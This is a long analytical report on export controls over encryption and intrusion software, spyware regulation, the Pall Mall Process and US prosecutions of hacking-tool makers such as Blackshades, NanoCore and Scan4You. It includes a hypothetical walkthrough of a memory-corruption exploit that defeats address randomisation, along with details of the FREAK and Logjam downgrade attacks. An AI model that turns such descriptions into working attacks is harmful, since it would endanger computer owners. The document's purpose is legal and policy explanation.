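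The courts probably mattered most for the new rule's source-code provision. The Ninth Circuit panel had ruled for Bernstein four months before the announcement, and Diffie and Landau believe officials feared that the Supreme Court would strike down controls on source code altogether. But the government could have met that danger by freeing published source code and keeping its controls on commercial products. Even the source-code provision was partly meant to take account of "open source" development, in which programmers share their source code freely, according to the rule as printed in the Federal Register (2000). By the late 1990s open source was a business as well as a hobby. If an open-source operating system left the United States without encryption, programmers abroad could easily add it.

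Opinion inside the government had shifted too. In 1996 the National Research Council's committee, 13 of whose 16 members had security clearances, concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Diffie and Landau add that the armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and needed it to be secure. They also point to a change in the government's proposals. Because officials had publicly defended the controls by talking about terrorists and drug dealers, their proposals came to suit police with court orders better than agencies that intercept foreign communications in bulk. The intelligence agencies, seeing less benefit to themselves, argued less strongly for the controls. This account of the agencies' motives is an inference, though a plausible one.

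Online commerce seems to have been the underlying cause, because it made encryption a concern for almost every large company and built support for the bills in Congress. SAFE best explains why the announcement came in September 1999. Foreign competition clearly mattered too, and events in 2000 are better evidence of this than the surveys. In June the European Union ended its internal encryption controls and freed exports to close partners. This put American companies at a disadvantage again, and in July the Clinton administration adopted similar rules for the same countries.

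The change lasted, even after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption a few weeks later, but neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he dropped the proposal.

### Did the controls fail?

The encryption controls did not keep strong encryption inside the United States, but they did delay its spread for a while. The National Research Council described their purpose as delaying that spread, and intelligence officials told its committee that they expected to lose ground in the long run. The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, because American companies made over half of the world's information-technology sales and few foreign companies offered everyday software with encryption built in.

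This is a problem for the claim that the controls were futile. Controls that only law-abiding companies follow can still have a large effect if those companies make the software most people use. A determined person in Paris could download a strong cipher in 1996, but most people there used whatever came with their browser. The committee warned that the controls were not the only reason few people abroad used encryption, since few Americans used it either and no law stopped them. It also accepted that major powers made their own ciphers, which American export rules could not restrict. So the controls mostly delayed encryption for ordinary users and businesses, and hardly affected the best-defended intelligence targets.

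The export limits also weakened the encryption that Americans used. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser in the United States and Canada with 128-bit encryption. The downloadable version was limited to 40 bits, because foreigners could download it too. Downloading was easier, so most Americans ended up with the weak version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 everywhere with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often would not. Companies had good reason to avoid making two versions, because they would have had to market and support both, and foreign customers would have known they were getting the weaker one.

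### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

People came to call these deliberately weakened versions "export-grade", and they outlasted the rules that had required them. To open a secure connection, a browser and a website first agree on a cipher that both support. In the 1990s websites had to support export-grade ciphers to serve customers with exportable browsers. After 2000 hardly anyone needed these ciphers, but many administrators never turned them off.

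In March 2015 Beurdouche and colleagues described a flaw called FREAK in *A Messy State of the Union*. Bugs in several popular programs let an attacker who controlled the network between a browser and a website make both use a 512-bit export-grade key that the browser had not requested. Researchers at the University of Michigan scanned the web and found that about 37% of secure servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted such keys. Breaking one took several hours and about $100 of rented computing time.

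Two months later, Adrian and colleagues described Logjam in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. Logjam was a related weakness in the design of the security protocol itself, and it affected another public-key method that export rules had limited to 512 bits. They found that 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After a week of computation on that number, they could break an individual connection in about a minute, which exposed 7% of the secure sites among the web's million most popular.

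These figures count exposed sites rather than victims, and the export rules were not the only cause of the exposure. Programmers wrote the bugs behind FREAK, and administrators had 15 years to remove the old ciphers. Still, nobody would have built the weak ciphers into the web's main security protocol if the government had not made them the easy way to export. In the 1990s, officials accepted weaker protection for Americans in exchange for easier interception abroad. They probably did not consider that an attacker with $100 could still benefit in 2015. By then almost anyone could exploit the 512-bit limit for whatever intelligence value it once had, so the later harm is a strong argument against the policy, even if the original delay was worth something.

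### What is still controlled

Encryption remains on the control list. After 2000 the government kept what the Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) called three tenets: review of products before sale, reporting after export, and licences for sales to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". The rules therefore came to depend much more on the buyer and much less on the strength of the cipher. Products for securing national telephone networks also faced stricter rules than those for small offices, because national networks are a main target of American interception.

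The current text of *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), places publicly available encryption source code outside the EAR. Until 2021, anyone who posted such code had to email the government its internet address or a copy. On 29 March 2021, BIS narrowed this duty to "non-standard cryptography", in a rule that its *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) describes as eliminating some reporting requirements for encryption. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains that open-source projects that implement a standard, publicly available cipher therefore need not send an email. A researcher who posts a cipher of their own invention, as someone in Bernstein's position in 1992 would, may still have to notify the government but need not wait for permission.

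BIS's guidance is less clear. *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* still says that published source code is no longer subject to the regulations "once the email notification per section 742.15(b) is sent", and doesn't mention that most projects no longer have to send one. Projects are bound by the regulation, not the guidance. The guidance also warns that a new product does not count as published merely because it contains open-source encryption. A company that builds an open-source cipher into an accounting program and sells it must still check how the rules classify the whole program.

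Published compiled programs remained under the EAR until 2011, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed published mass-market object code. The agency also removed other published encryption object code if the matching source code was public. It justified the change with the futility claim. Its explanation, quoted in Visual Compliance's *publicly available mass market encryption software*, was that no rule prevented anyone from publishing such software, and that once published it was "available for download by any end user without restriction".

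BIS has never accepted the speech claim in the same way. Section 742.15 still opens with the theory in Clinton's 1996 order that encryption software is controlled for what it does, not for the information it conveys. A few paragraphs later, it exempts published source code, which can encrypt just as well once compiled.

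## Why did the rules on intrusion software catch security research?

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their common control list. Their main target was spyware that private companies sell to governments. In 2012 researchers had found FinFisher, made by an Anglo-German group, in emails to Bahraini activists, and spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team on Moroccan journalists' computers. Such programs can copy people's messages, record what they type and switch on their microphones. The states also brought in licensing for internet monitoring centres, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015).

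The encryption rules had relied on a number, the length of the key. No number separates programs that break into computers from programs that protect them, so the negotiators described what intrusion software does. Their description fitted spyware well, but it also fitted much of the work of people who look for security holes so that someone can fix them.

### What the definition covered

A program had to pass two tests to count as intrusion software. Under the first, someone must have "specially designed or modified" it to do one of two things: avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or defeat "protective countermeasures", the features that stop a computer from running hostile code. The second test concerned the program's effects. It had to take or alter data on the device, or else divert another program from its normal course so that it carried out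 instructions from outside. In short:

(avoids detection OR defeats protection) AND (takes or alters data OR makes a program obey outside instructions)

A note excluded several kinds of product, including debuggers, copy-protection software and programs for tracking equipment. But neither test mentioned the consent of the computer's owner. Banks often hire specialists to break into the banks' own networks and look for weak points, which is called penetration testing. The specialists' programs can meet both tests as easily as FinFisher.

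The negotiators foresaw part of this problem. They left intrusion software itself off the list and controlled three things connected with it, which have these codes in the American version:

- 4A005: systems and equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.
- 4D004: software specially designed for the same purposes.
- 4E001.c: technology, meaning technical information, required to develop intrusion software.

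This structure makes sense for commercial spyware. A police officer uses a console to prepare an infected file for a particular phone, deliver it and collect the data that comes back. The program hidden on the phone is the intrusion software, and the console is the controlled system. Experts who took part in the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to curb the trade in such systems, not to control malware that researchers use for legitimate purposes. If they had controlled the hidden program too, an antivirus company might have needed a licence to send a sample to a colleague abroad.

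The third entry undid much of this. SIPRI explains that technology, under Wassenaar's general rules, can include diagrams, manuals or technical assistance. Researchers could therefore send malware abroad without a licence but might need one to explain how to build it.

### One flaw, reported abroad

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a chat program from a company in Munich. The program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the sender's name and never checks whether the name is longer. The eight bytes after that hold the address of the instruction the processor will go to next. A 72-byte name overwrites that address, so the sender can send the processor to a different instruction. Most computers make this harder by putting programs in random places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know which address to write. But the researcher finds a second flaw that makes the chat program send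 back part of its memory, and she can work out the addresses from that.

Her proof is two messages. The first obtains the addresses, and the second makes the recipient's computer open its calculator, a customary and harmless sign that an attack has worked. A program that takes advantage of a flaw like this is called an exploit. "Exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities," Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, said in Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015). Without one, he added, researchers cannot claim that the flaws they write about exist.

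She emails the company the two messages, a script that builds them for different versions of the program, and a four-page explanation. The messages are intrusion software because they defeat random memory placement, which the definition's notes list as a countermeasure, and make a program run outside instructions. The 2013 text did not control the messages themselves, but it did control the script, under 4D004, because the script generates and delivers intrusion software. The explanation probably fell under 4E001.c. An official might have decided that four pages about one bug were not "required" to develop intrusion software, but she would have had to ask or take the risk.

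So she could send the attack without a licence, but she probably needed one to send the explanation that would help the company repair the flaw. The licence requirement applied only once her own government had enacted the text, because Wassenaar decisions are not directly binding. The European Union enacted it at the end of 2014, before the United States had proposed a rule.

She could also have avoided the controls by posting everything on an open website, because Wassenaar generally exempts information in the public domain and US law excludes published software and technology. Criminals would then have learned of the flaw at the same time as the company. The controls therefore burdened private reports most, which give a company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it.

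### The American proposal of 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out its version in May 2015, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It kept the Wassenaar definition and proposed to require a licence for every destination except Canada. The proposal clearly covered the four-page explanation, because it stated that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Almost none of the usual licence exceptions would apply, apart from some for the US government's own purposes.

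BIS promised to look favourably on exports to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to certain foreign businesses that had a contract with the exporter. The Munich company had no contract with the Boston researcher, so officials would have judged her application case by case. BIS also planned to presume denial for any item with "zero-day exploit capabilities". A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Most flaws worth reporting are zero-days until somebody reports them, so the strictest policy would have applied to the most useful reports.

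Under the rule on deemed exports, the researcher would also have needed a licence to explain her method to a German colleague in the same laboratory. BIS reserved the right to demand the relevant source code from applicants.

BIS seems not to have intended these results. It wrote that it did not know what impact the rule would have and asked whether it would harm legitimate vulnerability research. It could have issued a final rule without asking, since the usual duty to consult the public does not apply to military and foreign affairs.

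### Three kinds of objection

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later counted "almost 300" comments. The Federal Register's page for *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) shows 264 submitted through the government's website, and the others may have come by email or on paper. BIS sorted the objections into three kinds in *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters argued that the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe what governments wanted to control. Many thought the licensing burden would fall on ordinary transactions that make computers safer. Many warned that the control on technology could cripple research.

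In October 2014, before the proposal, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues made the fullest technical argument in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*. They argued that the definition confused a technique with one of its uses. Diverting a program from its normal course is a standard method in software engineering. Microsoft's Detours library does this so that engineers can monitor or patch a program while it runs. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing how Windows ran, which let it protect people before Microsoft offered anything comparable.

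These examples prove less than Bratus and colleagues thought. They show that ordinary software can pass the second test, but a program also had to pass the first, and a patching library need not be designed to avoid detection or defeat protection. Their example of automatic exploit generation is much stronger. Researchers write programs that search other software for flaws and build working exploits for those flaws, so that companies can decide which to repair first. Such a program is specially designed to generate intrusion software, even if nobody ever uses it in an attack.

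They also compared the new controls to the encryption rules of the 1990s and called the new controls a prior restraint on publishing security research. That was an overstatement, because published research would mostly have been exempt. The comparison fits private exchanges between researchers better, but no court considered the comparison because BIS abandoned the proposal first.

Some evidence of harm came from outside the United States. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a contest it ran in Tokyo that paid researchers to break into phones, because it found Japan's version of the controls too hard to comply with. Privacy International, which supported regulation, had named overreach as one of the main dangers of controlling surveillance systems in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*.

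BIS tried to reassure people by publishing answers to common questions. In a comment to the agency that July, Bratus (2015) argued that the language was still broad and ambiguous despite those answers.

### Could a better definition have worked?

Bratus and colleagues proposed that the rules cover "exfiltration software" instead of intrusion software. They defined it as software that sends data out of a computer without the informed permission of the person who created the data or of someone who runs the machine. They reasoned that spyware is useless to a government that never receives the stolen data. Their definition would exclude Detours. It would also exclude the Boston researcher's exploit, because the exploit opens a calculator and doesn't send anyone's files anywhere.

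This proposal better described what the Wassenaar states feared, but it had gaps. A company could have escaped control if it sold only the means of breaking into phones and left the customer to write the part that copies messages, or if it sold a program that wipes disks. The proposal also depended on permission, which nobody can determine from code alone, because the same program may have permission to run on one computer but not on another.

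Bratus (2015) took this further in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, arguing that export officials like to judge a technology by its inherent capabilities because this spares them from judging anyone's intent, and that the approach fails for software. This is the strong form of the dual-use claim, and it seems largely right for break-in tools. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), who reviewed the dispute after the renegotiation, also found many ambiguities in attempts to define cyber weapons rigorously. Governments may still be able to write a workable rule, because they can also specify who receives the software and for what purpose.

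### The renegotiation, and the American rule of 2021

BIS gave up on amending its proposal. American negotiators went back to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2016 and 2017, and in December 2017 the members published three changes.

- They replaced "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it by "command and control", which describes a spyware console more closely.
- They exempted technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident.
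- They exempted products that only deliver ordinary software updates.

None of these changes altered the 2013 definition of intrusion software, which still applies. The second change helped researchers most. It defines vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to the people responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them. The Boston researcher could now send Munich her four-page explanation without a licence. Her script was still controlled under 4D004, because the exemption applied only to technology and she had designed the script to generate intrusion software.

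The United States implemented the revised text in a rule that BIS published in October 2021 and that took effect in March 2022. The rule solved the problem of the script with a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets people send controlled tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran, and it restricts exports to governments, and to many private customers, in countries of concern.

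Under this rule the researcher can send the script to Munich without a licence. If a private company in Beijing had made the chat program, she could still send the script there, because the restriction on private customers does not apply to vulnerability disclosure. She would need a licence to send the script to a Chinese government agency, but not to send the explanation.

Nobody may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's authorisation. The American rule therefore took account of consent, which the 2013 definition had ignored. The older encryption controls have their own licence exception, so an exporter might have avoided this condition by adding encryption to a hacking tool and exporting it under that exception. BIS therefore added the same condition to the encryption exception when it finished the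 rule in May 2022.

BIS received only 12 comments this time (Federal Register, 2022). This suggests that the changes had met the main objections, though some people may have lost interest after six years. Commenters still wanted the exemption to cover exploits shared to study a technique, which researchers often do without reporting a particular flaw to anyone who could repair it. BIS declined, saying that much of what they described had never been controlled. It also kept a requirement that exporters sometimes check whether a foreign researcher works for a government, although one commenter warned that this would discourage international work.

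The law firm Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware* (2021) argued that even after these changes, the rule imposed new duties mostly on people doing important security work and restricted only a "small sliver" of questionable activity. The burden was much lighter than in 2015, but researchers still had to work out which exception applied before sending a tool, even when there was no reason to refuse a licence for it.

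### Did the controls restrain spyware?

The American licensing figures are little help, because they are forecasts of paperwork. Export records for 2020 showed 980 shipments, worth $39 million, under the older entries that the 2021 rule amended. Of these, 120 went to countries where BIS assumed that ACE would be unavailable. BIS had no records for the new intrusion-software entries, so it started from all American exports of telecommunications, computer and information-technology services, took the share of exports in general that needed a licence, and assumed an average shipment of $40,000:

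$55.657 billion × 12.1% ÷ $40,000 ≈ 168,000 shipments

It then estimated that 0.6% of these would qualify for ACE and that 0.03%, or about 50, would need a licence. It did not explain either percentage. Adding the 120 gave 170 new applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520 in staff time. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody offered another figure. Even a perfect forecast could not have shown which governments had failed to get spyware. Many of the best-known vendors were also not American.

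Italy used the controls to restrain the spyware vendor Hacking Team only after an intruder published the company's internal emails in July 2015. The emails recorded dealings with governments such as Sudan's and Ethiopia's. Italian officials had earlier used the controls to give the company a general licence to export its spyware to many countries. They revoked it in 2016, and Hacking Team then had to seek approval for individual sales outside the European Union. In 2019 the company became Memento Labs under new owners, and it was still supplying spyware to governments in 2025.

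German prosecutors went further in 2023, charging four former FinFisher managers with exporting spyware to Turkey without a licence. The company was insolvent by then. Such cases concern breaches of licensing rules, not the broader question of when the maker of a hacking tool is guilty of its misuse.

Vendors could also move. The founder of Intellexa, which sold the spyware Predator, did business in Cyprus until police there investigated a surveillance van he had shown to a reporter. The group then moved its main operations to Greece. The intrusion-software controls had little to do with the move, but it shows how easily a vendor can change countries. Greek officials later confirmed that they had licensed the export of Predator to Madagascar. Israel, where several leading vendors began, does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, though it has its own licensing rules. The Atlantic Council's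 *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) mapped 435 connected entities in 42 countries, including vendors, suppliers and investors.

These cases support only half of the futility claim. Foreign production weakened the controls, but free copying hardly mattered. Unlike PGP, which anyone could post and run, commercial spyware needs new exploits and technical support from its vendor, because phone makers keep repairing the flaws it depends on. A stolen copy soon stops working on up-to-date phones. A government could therefore cut off a customer by stopping the vendor's support. Officials in Italy and Greece instead licensed exports to governments with poor human-rights records.

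### From defining software to naming companies

Partly for this reason, governments began to act against particular companies. In November 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) announced restrictions on four firms. Two of them were the Israeli vendors NSO Group and Candiru, which the bureau accused of supplying spyware to foreign governments. In 2023 the Commerce Department added four companies linked to Intellexa, in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and North Macedonia, for what HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List* described as trafficking in cyber exploits.

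The Entity List restricts what others may send to a vendor, whereas the Wassenaar controls restrict what the vendor may sell. Exporters need a licence, which BIS seldom grants, before they supply a listed company with American goods, software or technology. Because the list names companies, officials don't have to define intrusion software, and penetration testers who use similar techniques are unaffected. But officials need evidence against each company, and they must keep up as companies change their names and suppliers.

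By 2026, additions to the Entity List were no longer keeping up with the spyware market. BIS added 143 entities of all kinds in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) warned that a list loses value when it stops growing, because buyers keep finding new intermediaries. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), a study of brokers and resellers, found that these intermediaries connect much of the spyware market and that current policies hardly deal with them.

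Some members of Congress still see the list as useful. In September 2026, two senators and a congressman asked the Commerce Department to add three Indian firms to it, accusing them of hacking Americans to influence lawsuits, according to SC Media's *US lawmakers ask government to ban 3 hack-for-hire firms* (2026). Firms like these sell break-ins as a service, so an export control on hacking software may never apply if their staff work in their own country and send the client only stolen emails.

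The European Union's 2021 export regulation set a rule based on use. It covers "cyber-surveillance items", which it defines as items designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. This definition is closer to what Bratus and colleagues had proposed than to the 2013 definition. Even an unlisted item needs a licence if the authorities notify the exporter that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter who learns of such a use must report it. The regulation widened the grounds for stopping a sale, but national officials still decide on each sale.

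### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to bring governments, companies and campaigners together over commercial hacking tools. British intelligence now estimates that about 100 countries have bought such tools. The process first produced *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which is voluntary and has 27 signatories. On 11 November 2026, 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed a second set of guidelines, this one for companies. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that delegates from 43 countries had attended the conference.

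Under the guidelines, vendors should vet their customers, build in safeguards and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk. This is incompatible with the claim that responsibility lies with the user, at least for companies that know their customers and can stop serving them. But the guidelines carry no penalties. Starks (2026) reported in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that the campaign group Access Now had wanted compulsory "kill switches", which would let a vendor disable a customer's system. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute, told Starks that there was no clear way to track what countries were doing to carry out either document.

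*International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), from the industry coalition Cybersecurity Tech Accord, reported little evidence that any signatory of the 2025 code had changed its behaviour. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven signatory countries, including the United States, France and Germany. Israel and India had not joined the Pall Mall Process by July 2026, according to Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*. Some critics feared that NSO might use the process to repair its reputation and get American sanctions eased. Diplomats replied that they would not consult companies under sanctions.

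Alexandra Paulus, a security researcher in Berlin, told Panagiotopoulos that many governments, especially those with modest intelligence agencies, consider these tools important to national security and are unlikely to accept any organization that could hold them to account. This may be the most serious obstacle, because the same governments buy spyware and license its export.

The Pall Mall Process's 2025 code refers to "researcher controls". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins on Governance of Hacking Tools* warned that governments could use the phrase to justify restrictive licensing of security researchers.

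## When have makers of hacking tools been convicted?

Export control officials judge a tool before it leaves the country, and they often know little about its maker. Prosecutors take up a case later and may have the maker's advertisements, private messages and payment records. If those show that the maker wanted people to commit crimes with the tool, it is hard to argue that only the users are to blame.

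In five well-documented American cases between 2015 and 2019, prosecutors won convictions against people who had made or run tools that others used for computer crime. Four defendants pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted the fifth. The makers of some very similar programs have never faced charges, so something other than the code must explain much of the difference in treatment.

### Design, knowledge or intent

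The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to break into or damage computers without authorisation, but it contains no general offence of making a hacking tool. Prosecutors charge toolmakers under two doctrines that apply to nearly every federal crime. Someone who takes a step to help a crime, intending it to succeed, aids and abets it and is as guilty as the person who commits it. Someone who agrees with another person to commit a crime is guilty of conspiracy, usually once one of them has taken a step towards it. Both doctrines require proof of intent, and both can apply even if the tool is an ordinary object.

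Under federal wiretap law (section 2512 of the criminal code), it is an offence to make, sell or advertise a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The maker must know, or have reason to know, this about the design, but need not want anyone to commit a crime.

European laws combine design, knowledge and intent in other ways.

| Law | What the tool must be | What the maker must know or intend |
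|---|---|---|
| US: aiding and abetting a CFAA offence | Anything that helps | Intends to help the crime |
| US: conspiracy | Anything | Knowingly joins an agreement to commit the crime |
| US: wiretap law, section 2512 | Primarily useful, by design, for secret interception | Knows of that design, or has reason to |
| UK: Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any article, including a program | Intends it for a computer offence, or supplies it believing that such use is likely |
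| Germany: Criminal Code, section 202c | A program whose purpose is a computer offence | Has such an offence in view, their own or someone else's |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Designed or adapted primarily for computer offences | Intends that someone use it for one |

The Budapest Convention is a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that the United States has joined. Its drafters considered limiting Article 6 to tools made exclusively for crime, but decided that prosecutors would hardly ever be able to prove this. The article therefore covers tools made "primarily" for crime. It creates no liability for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. It also lets states opt out of most of its provisions, and the United States did so for tools that damage data or disrupt systems. American prosecutors handle those tools with charges of conspiracy or aiding and abetting.

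Britain's offence is the broadest of these, because it applies whatever the program was designed for and doesn't always require criminal intent. Suppose a programmer in Leeds writes a program that checks whether a company's staff have chosen common passwords. She posts it on her website for administrators, but believes somebody will probably try it on a stranger's accounts. That belief alone would not make her guilty of aiding and abetting in the United States, and in Germany she could answer that her program has a lawful purpose. But she falls within the wording of section 3A, because she supplied the program believing it was likely to be used in an offence.

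### Blackshades and the owner's permission

Alex Yücel, a Swedish citizen, ran the organisation that sold Blackshades, a program for controlling another person's computer remotely. Such programs are called remote-access tools, or RATs, and technicians use similar ones to repair office computers. A Blackshades customer could secretly read a victim's files, record their typing and switch on their webcam. The program could also send infected links to the victim's contacts in the victim's name. Several thousand people in more than 100 countries bought it, typically for $40, and infected more than half a million computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swedish Co-Creator Of “Blackshades” Malware That Enabled Users Around The World*.

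Yücel asked the court to dismiss the charge of distributing malicious software. He argued that the CFAA was too vague to apply to him, and that remote-access tools are legal and administrators everywhere use them. Judge Kevin Castel refused in *United States v. Yucel* (2015). The statute defines damage as any "impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program or a system. Castel reasoned that a new computer responds only to its owner's commands, whereas one with Blackshades secretly installed also responds to a stranger's, which is an impairment even if the stranger never deletes a file. When an employee lets a technician take over a computer to fix it, the technician's tool does no damage, because the owner has authorised the change.

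The law can treat two programs with the same functions differently if one was installed with the computer owner's permission and the other was not. Permission is hard to use as a basis for an export list, as the dispute over intrusion software showed, but it is much easier to use at a trial, where victims can testify that they never agreed to the installation. The dual-use claim therefore did little to help Yücel, because the prosecutors had never denied that remote control has lawful uses.

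The ruling offers less guidance on people who only sell such tools, because prosecutors also alleged that Yücel had used the malware himself. They said his server held thousands of stolen usernames and passwords, and that he had told a business partner by email that he had stolen credit card numbers. Castel had no speech claim to decide, and he applied the vagueness test for statutes that do not threaten First Amendment interests.

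Yücel pleaded guilty before trial, and in June 2015 Castel sentenced him to 57 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $200,000. Prosecutors also pursued his customers. Kyle Fedorek, who had stolen account information from more than 400 people, received two years, and Marlen Rappa, who had spied on victims through their webcams, received a year and a day. Prosecutors in this case blamed both the toolmaker and the users, whereas the user-responsibility claim assumes that only one of them can be blamed.

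### Two tools "for administrators"

Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas seemed a better example of a programmer arrested for other people's crimes. He sold a RAT called NanoCore and a licensing system called Net Seal, which kept people from running a program they had not paid for. After his arrest, the Daily Beast described him as a "Hacker Who Hacked No One". Huddleston said he had meant NanoCore for administrators and had revoked the licences of customers who boasted of using it illegally. He added that criminals had also used the commercial tools TeamViewer and VNC for years, and the FBI had not turned up at those companies' headquarters with guns drawn.

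The journalist Brian Krebs was sceptical. He noted on his site, Krebs on Security (2017), that Huddleston had marketed NanoCore on Hackforums, a forum full of inexperienced hackers looking for easy tools. Huddleston had also supplied Net Seal to Zachary Shames, a student who sold a program for recording keystrokes. Shames made at least a thousand payments to Huddleston. According to the indictment, more than 3,000 people used Shames's program to get into over 16,000 computers. Allison Nixon of the security company Flashpoint thought that Net Seal existed mainly to protect sellers' income, and that Huddleston had a strong financial reason to "play ignorant".

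Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the digital-rights group EFF, told Krebs that he did not think the charges made it illegal to sell a RAT, and that EFF would have been very interested if they had. He thought the case depended on what Huddleston knew and intended, and he expected the government to have some difficulty convicting such a sympathetic defendant.

Prosecutors had less difficulty making their case than Huddleston expected. They produced Skype logs in which he routinely helped buyers work out how to get into other people's computers secretly, Krebs on Security (2018) reported. In July 2017, Huddleston pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and admitted that he had intended his products for malicious use. The judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific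 Malware*.

His complaint about TeamViewer was fair if we consider only the code. The revoked licences helped his case less than they first appeared to, because while they may have shown that he disapproved of some customers, they also showed that he knew what customers were doing and could cut them off. A programmer who posts a tool on an open website usually knows much less about its users and cannot cut them off.

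Colton Grubbs of Kentucky also said that his product, LuminosityLink, was for systems administrators. He sold it to more than 6,000 people for $39.99 each, or about $240,000 in total. He first pleaded not guilty, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Plea Agreement* (2018) gives an unusually detailed account of the facts he eventually admitted.

Grubbs sold the program on his own website and in a section of Hackforums for hacking tools. He emphasised in his marketing that a customer could install it without the victim noticing, stop security software from removing it, and use the victim's computer and electricity to earn virtual currency. He answered customers' private messages about controlling victims' computers undetected. He organised at least nineteen volunteers to give free support, knowing that many of the people they advised wanted to break into computers.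 When he learned that the FBI was about to search his apartment, he warned the person who collected his payments to "clean your room", removed the hard drives from his computer, and asked his roommate to hide his laptop in the roommate's car.

According to the agreement, Grubbs knew that "some customers" would use the program for intrusions. That knowledge alone would have been weak support for a conspiracy charge, since the makers of TeamViewer presumably know the same about some of their customers. The private messages and the support team made the charge stronger, because Grubbs used them to keep helping people whose plans he knew. Prosecutors dropped seven of the ten counts when he pleaded guilty. He was sentenced to 30 months in prison and forfeited 114 bitcoin, then worth more than $725,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stanford Man Sentenced to 30 Months for Computer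 Intrusion Crimes*.

### Scan4You, the case that went to trial

Ruslans Bondars, who lived in Latvia, and his childhood friend Jurijs Martisevs ran Scan4You, a website where customers paid to find out whether antivirus programs would detect a file. Bondars did not sell a program that could break into anything. Ordinary scanning sites share the files they check with antivirus companies, which can then update their products, but Scan4You promised not to. Someone writing malware could therefore keep changing it until no antivirus program recognised it, without alerting the companies.

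According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, one Scan4you customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from American shops, which cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer used the service while developing Citadel, malware that infected over 11 million computers. In the same announcement, a senior official said that the department made "no distinction" between such services and the hackers they assist.

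The law does make a distinction, because the prosecutors had to prove Bondars's intent separately. His defence was that he had built a legitimate service and did not know what any particular customer was planning. This had some basis, since a company might want to scan a confidential file without giving copies to a dozen antivirus firms. His lawyer also tried to show a need for anonymity by questioning an FBI agent about Trend Micro, an antivirus company that, according to Bondars, had improperly accessed Scan4You's administrative page.

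After a five-day trial in May 2018, the jury convicted Bondars of conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and aiding and abetting computer intrusions. It acquitted him of aiding and abetting wire fraud. The judge put the losses at $20.5 billion, far more than the losses caused by the two customers the department described, and sentenced him to 168 months in prison.

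In *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, Judge Albert Diaz (2020) wrote on appeal that aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act that furthers the offence and an intent to facilitate it. A person has that intent if they actively take part in a criminal scheme "knowing its extent and character". Creating and selling Scan4You was the act. For the intent, Diaz relied on how Bondars and Martisevs had advertised and run the site. They used aliases, promoted the site on hacking forums, called it a "malware scan" and carried advertisements for other malware. They also carried on as usual after discussing a business partner's arrest and an article that named Scan4You as perhaps the best-known service for criminals who wanted to evade antivirus software. Martisevs testified that they had used the site to improve malware of their own.

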